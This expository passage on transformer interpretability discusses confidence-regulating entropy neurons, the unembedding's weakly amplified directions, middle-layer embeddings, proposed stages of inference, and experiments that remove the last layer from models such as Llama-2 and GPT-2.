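Multiplying the whole stream by a constant leaves the logits unchanged, but lengthening it in only some directions does not. Suppose the unembedding reads component a of the stream and ignores component b. After the final norm, the logit is proportional to

a / √(a² + b²)

With a = 3, raising b from 0 to 4 cuts the logit to 3/5 of its value. All the other logits shrink by the same factor, so the tokens keep their ranking but the model becomes less confident. If there are only two candidates and their logits differ by 4, the likelier one has a probability of 98.2 per cent. After the change, the difference is 2.4 and the probability is 91.7 per cent.

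If b starts at 0, it must rise to 0.48 times a to cut the logits by 10 per cent. In GPT-2 XL, where the norm ends at a little over 200, that takes a vector of norm about 100, roughly as long as the whole output of a late MLP. A model can make the same cut with a shorter vector by keeping b large all the time. With a = 3, raising b from 0 to 1 lowers the logits by 5 per cent, but raising it from 4 to 5 lowers them by 14 per cent.

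*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) describes neurons in the last MLP that work this way. A neuron is one entry of the MLP's hidden vector, and its output weights are the vector it adds to the residual stream when active. Earlier researchers had found neurons with very large output weights that barely affected the logits directly, and named them entropy neurons. A prediction has high entropy when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. Since these weights stay large despite weight decay, they presumably do something useful.

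In GPT-2 small, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions. To test whether these neurons act through the final LayerNorm, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated this with the LayerNorm's denominator held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For six entropy neurons, fixing the denominator removed a large part of the effect, and in some cases most of it.

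Repeated text gives the clearest example. When GPT-2 small reads a passage of 100 tokens twice in a row, it becomes much more confident the second time. Holding one entropy neuron at its average activation from the first reading lowered the entropy of the model's predictions on the second by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident. The neuron responds to attention heads that detect repetition, and disabling three of these heads returned its activation almost to its first-reading level. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and limits the loss when the model is confidently wrong.

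Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. They found other last-layer neurons that regulate confidence without relying on the final norm, by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is. One of these neurons in Pythia 410M makes the model less confident by suppressing common tokens, which is surprising because models usually give common tokens more probability when uncertain. They suggest that without this neuron, the model would predict common tokens more often than they occur.

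If entropy neurons work through the final norm, they should stop working without it. Baroni and colleagues tested this in the GPT-2 models where they had replaced every LayerNorm's standard deviation with a constant. Fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average value raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, and the average gap between its confidence and accuracy was 0.034, compared with about 0.019. Fine-tuning alone also weakened the neurons, and Baroni and colleagues suspect that the overconfidence has other causes too.

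Entropy neurons may not explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found largely the same entropy neurons before and after post-training, with very similar weights. But a neuron could still be more or less active after post-training, which comparing weights would not show.

The directions that the unembedding amplifies least can also affect the prediction directly. In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) changed the final residual stream only along the 5 per cent of directions that affect the logits least, while holding the final norm's scale fixed. In ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models, these changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

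This is possible because only the logits of plausible tokens matter much. If "cup" and "glass" each have a probability of one half, a small change in the difference between their logits determines which is more likely, while the same change between two very unlikely tokens has no visible effect. Xu found that the two leading candidates often differ along these weakly amplified directions, even though the vocabulary as a whole varies little along them. Most of the extra loss came from a tenth of the texts. The result is compatible with Stolfo and colleagues' finding that entropy neurons have a small direct effect. But it means that a vector written into a weakly amplified direction can change which token the model ranks first, as well as its confidence.

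### Middle layers as text embeddings

If the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, their vectors should be less useful for other purposes. Skean and colleagues tested this on 32 tasks that use a model's vectors to classify, cluster or rank texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average advantage ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

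The last layers did worse than earlier ones in Pythia, Llama 3, BERT, and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary of the text. BERT is a Post-LN model whose residual stream norm does not grow with depth, so norm growth can't be the general reason.

Skean and colleagues connect this advantage to a dip in the entropy of directions (introduced in the previous section) in Pythia's middle layers. They attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each token from those before it. In BERT, which sees the text on both sides of a missing word, entropy stays high across all layers. The dip is deeper in larger Pythia models, up to 1 billion parameters, the largest they tested. But Mamba is also autoregressive, and its entropy changes much less with depth, so the training objective cannot be the whole explanation.

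*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces the dip to massive activations instead. A single very long vector can hold nearly all of a prompt's squared length, so the effective number of directions falls close to one even if the other tokens have not changed. The paper proves that massive activations reduce the entropy, and reports that massive activations, attention sinks and the dip emerge together in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. Experiments that removed the massive activations supported the theory.

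Two of Skean and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The dip was strong after each addition to the residual stream but mild in the sub-layer outputs, as expected if an early layer writes a huge value that stays in the stream. The dip also deepened during training, and over the same period massive activations came to dominate the first token's vector in Pythia-410M. Entropy would then rise late because these values are removed near the end of the network.

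This explains the entropy but not the embedding scores. Middle layers also produced better embeddings in BERT and Mamba, where the dip is weak or absent, so a layer's usefulness seems to depend on something other than the dip.

Image models show how much the training objective matters. Skean and colleagues tested how well each layer's vectors supported image classification. In four models, accuracy rose through the last layers. In AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch from the preceding patches, accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the entropy also dipped. One of the four, ViT, learned from labelled images, so the test closely matched what its last layers had learned to do. BEiT fits this explanation less well, because it learned to reconstruct hidden patches, yet its last layers were still the best for classification.

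### Stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, propose that language models process text in four stages:

1. The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. The next layers build up features of the text but make little progress towards a prediction.
3. From about the middle, many neurons jointly turn these features into candidate tokens.
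4. The last layers adjust the resulting probabilities, mainly by suppressing candidates.

The evidence comes from GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. One method was the logit lens, which applies the final norm and the unembedding to the stream at an earlier layer, as if the network ended there. Another was to classify MLP neurons by their direct effect on the logits. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a small set of tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a small set. Prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the network and peaked at about 85 per cent of the depth. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers.

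In the last stage, called "residual sharpening", predictions often become more confident, but in some Pythia models their entropy rose in the final layers. Lad and colleagues suggest that suppression neurons can also reduce confidence in the top candidate. Entropy neurons in the last MLP could also raise the entropy.

Later studies mostly confirm the late refinement but divide the earlier layers differently. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* finds that Pythia-6.9B already produces guesses at the first layer. More than 75 per cent of these guesses are among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33 per cent of the final predictions, and the final layer overturns about 80 per cent of them. The paper used the tuned lens, which first applies a trained linear map to each layer's vectors and can therefore detect information that the plain logit lens misses. This may explain why Lad and colleagues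 saw so little progress towards a prediction in the first half.

The paper also includes a test without a lens. The researchers took the stream from a prompt that asks whether a text is positive or negative, and inserted it while Pythia-6.9B was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter from A to D when they inserted the stream in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a late one. This supports the paper's finding that late layers choose among answers the model has already collected.

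Late refinement also occurs in models that do not predict text from left to right. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that late layers of diffusion models are much better at directly predicting tokens than early layers, which have little ability to do so. *From Words to Amino Acids* reports that predictions in protein models generally move closer to the final output with depth. Such measures somewhat favour the last layers because they compare each layer's predictions with the model's own output.

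Predictions can be refined without a compressed middle stage. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* describes three phases: mixing information across tokens, compression and refinement. But *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) examined models that run the same layers repeatedly and found no consistent compression, although their predictions still converged step by step. The refinement is therefore better established than any particular number of stages. Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that stages can overlap.

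Instruction tuning can also move the refinement later. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models approach their final predictions later in the network than their base versions do. When the researchers swapped groups of MLPs between the two versions, the late groups had the largest effect on this delay.

### Removing the last layer

Many deep layers change the stream only slightly and do similar work, so removing a few of them can have little effect on performance. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of layers and then repaired the models with a small amount of fine-tuning. Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly level until they had removed about half the layers in Llama-2 models, 35 per cent in Mistral 7B and 20 per cent in Qwen models. Beyond those points, it fell abruptly to chance. The loss on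 ordinary text rose steadily as they removed more layers, and scores on school maths problems fell with any removal.

They always kept the final layer. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, measured what happens without it in Llama-2 7B, using 100 samples from a collection of books:

| Part removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention module of the last layer | 7.65 |
| MLP of the last layer | 12.35 |
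| The whole last layer | 13.37 |

Removing the last layer raises perplexity by 76 per cent. In a compressed version of the same model, removing the five layers that least changed the direction of the residual stream raised perplexity by only 42 per cent, from 8.03 to 11.42.

Nearly all of the damage from removing the last layer comes from losing its MLP. Men and colleagues suggest that this MLP works as part of the token classifier. The unembedding can only compute weighted sums of the residual stream's coordinates, but together with the last MLP it forms a non-linear classifier that can respond to combinations of features. There is also no later layer to compensate for losing this MLP, whereas the layers above a removed middle layer can partly make up for its loss.

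The damage from removing the last layer has little to do with massive activations. In Llama-2 7B, the MLP of layer 31 cancels these activations, and it remains when layer 32 is removed. Some of the damage could come from poor confidence, since removing the last MLP also removes its entropy neurons. Multiplying all the shortened model's logits by a single fitted constant would test this. Any resulting drop in perplexity would show how much of the damage came from poor confidence, and the rest would be due to worse candidate tokens.

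The layers just before the last one are easier to replace. Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers, working backward from the second-to-last. Without fine-tuning, this quickly and severely degraded the models, even on MMLU. With fine-tuning, the results were almost as good as those from removing the most redundant block. So the last layer depends on the form of input it normally receives, but a model can adapt to a new form with little training.

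The last layer does not stand out in every experiment. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that removing any other layer barely raised perplexity. Removing the first layer does so much harm that a 76 per cent rise could look negligible in comparison, but models may also differ. Lad and colleagues found that swapping the last two layers ruined Pythia's predictions but left GPT-2's largely intact. They suspect that GPT-2 is more robust because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters.

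Similarity measurements also show that the last layer behaves differently, though they are weaker evidence. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) finds that in Llama-2 7B and 13B, the last layer changes the direction of the residual stream more than any other layer. Gromov and colleagues found the largest or nearly the largest angles across blocks that include the final layer. If these measurements used the library's default output, the gains of the final norm could have caused part of the measured change. The removal experiments avoid this problem because they measure predictions.

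### Specialisation, outweighing and gradients

The overwriting argument is different. It holds that the last layers are unusual because they need large outputs to affect a residual stream whose norm has grown. As this predicts, the norm of the MLP outputs grew with depth and peaked in the final layers in all eleven models that Lad and colleagues measured. But the need to outweigh earlier content should increase gradually, and the stream's norm is almost as large at the second-to-last layer as at the last. The argument alone doesn't easily explain why fine-tuning can make up for the loss of many deep layers in Llama-2 models while the last MLP is so important.

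Entropy neurons distinguish the two accounts more clearly. To outweigh an old prediction, a neuron would have to write in directions that the unembedding maps to the logits. Entropy neurons write in directions that the unembedding almost ignores, and they lose their effect when the final norm no longer responds to the stream's length. Their function is therefore specific to the output. But the size of their outputs depends on the stream's length, because a longer stream requires a longer added vector to shrink the logits by the same factor. The two accounts can both be right, with growth setting how large the last layers' outputs must be and the unembedding determining what they contain.

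Gradient size is a weaker explanation for the last layers' behaviour. In an untrained Post-LN model, gradients are largest near the output, which might help explain why BERT-Large depends so heavily on its deep layers. In Pre-LN, gradients are larger in the early layers and nearly equal across the deeper ones, yet Llama-2 7B still has an unusually important last MLP. The source of the gradient is more relevant than its size, because the last layer learns only from the prediction error at its own token. That would lead it to specialise for the output, so this supports the specialisation account.

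Designs that normalise the main path, such as KiteNorm, would allow a more direct test of whether the last layer's special role depends on norm growth. Their final layers also feed an unembedding, but the norm of their residual stream stays small. If removing the last MLP from such a model did as much damage as it does in Llama-2 7B, and removing the layers before it did as little as it does there, the last layer's special role would not depend on norm growth.
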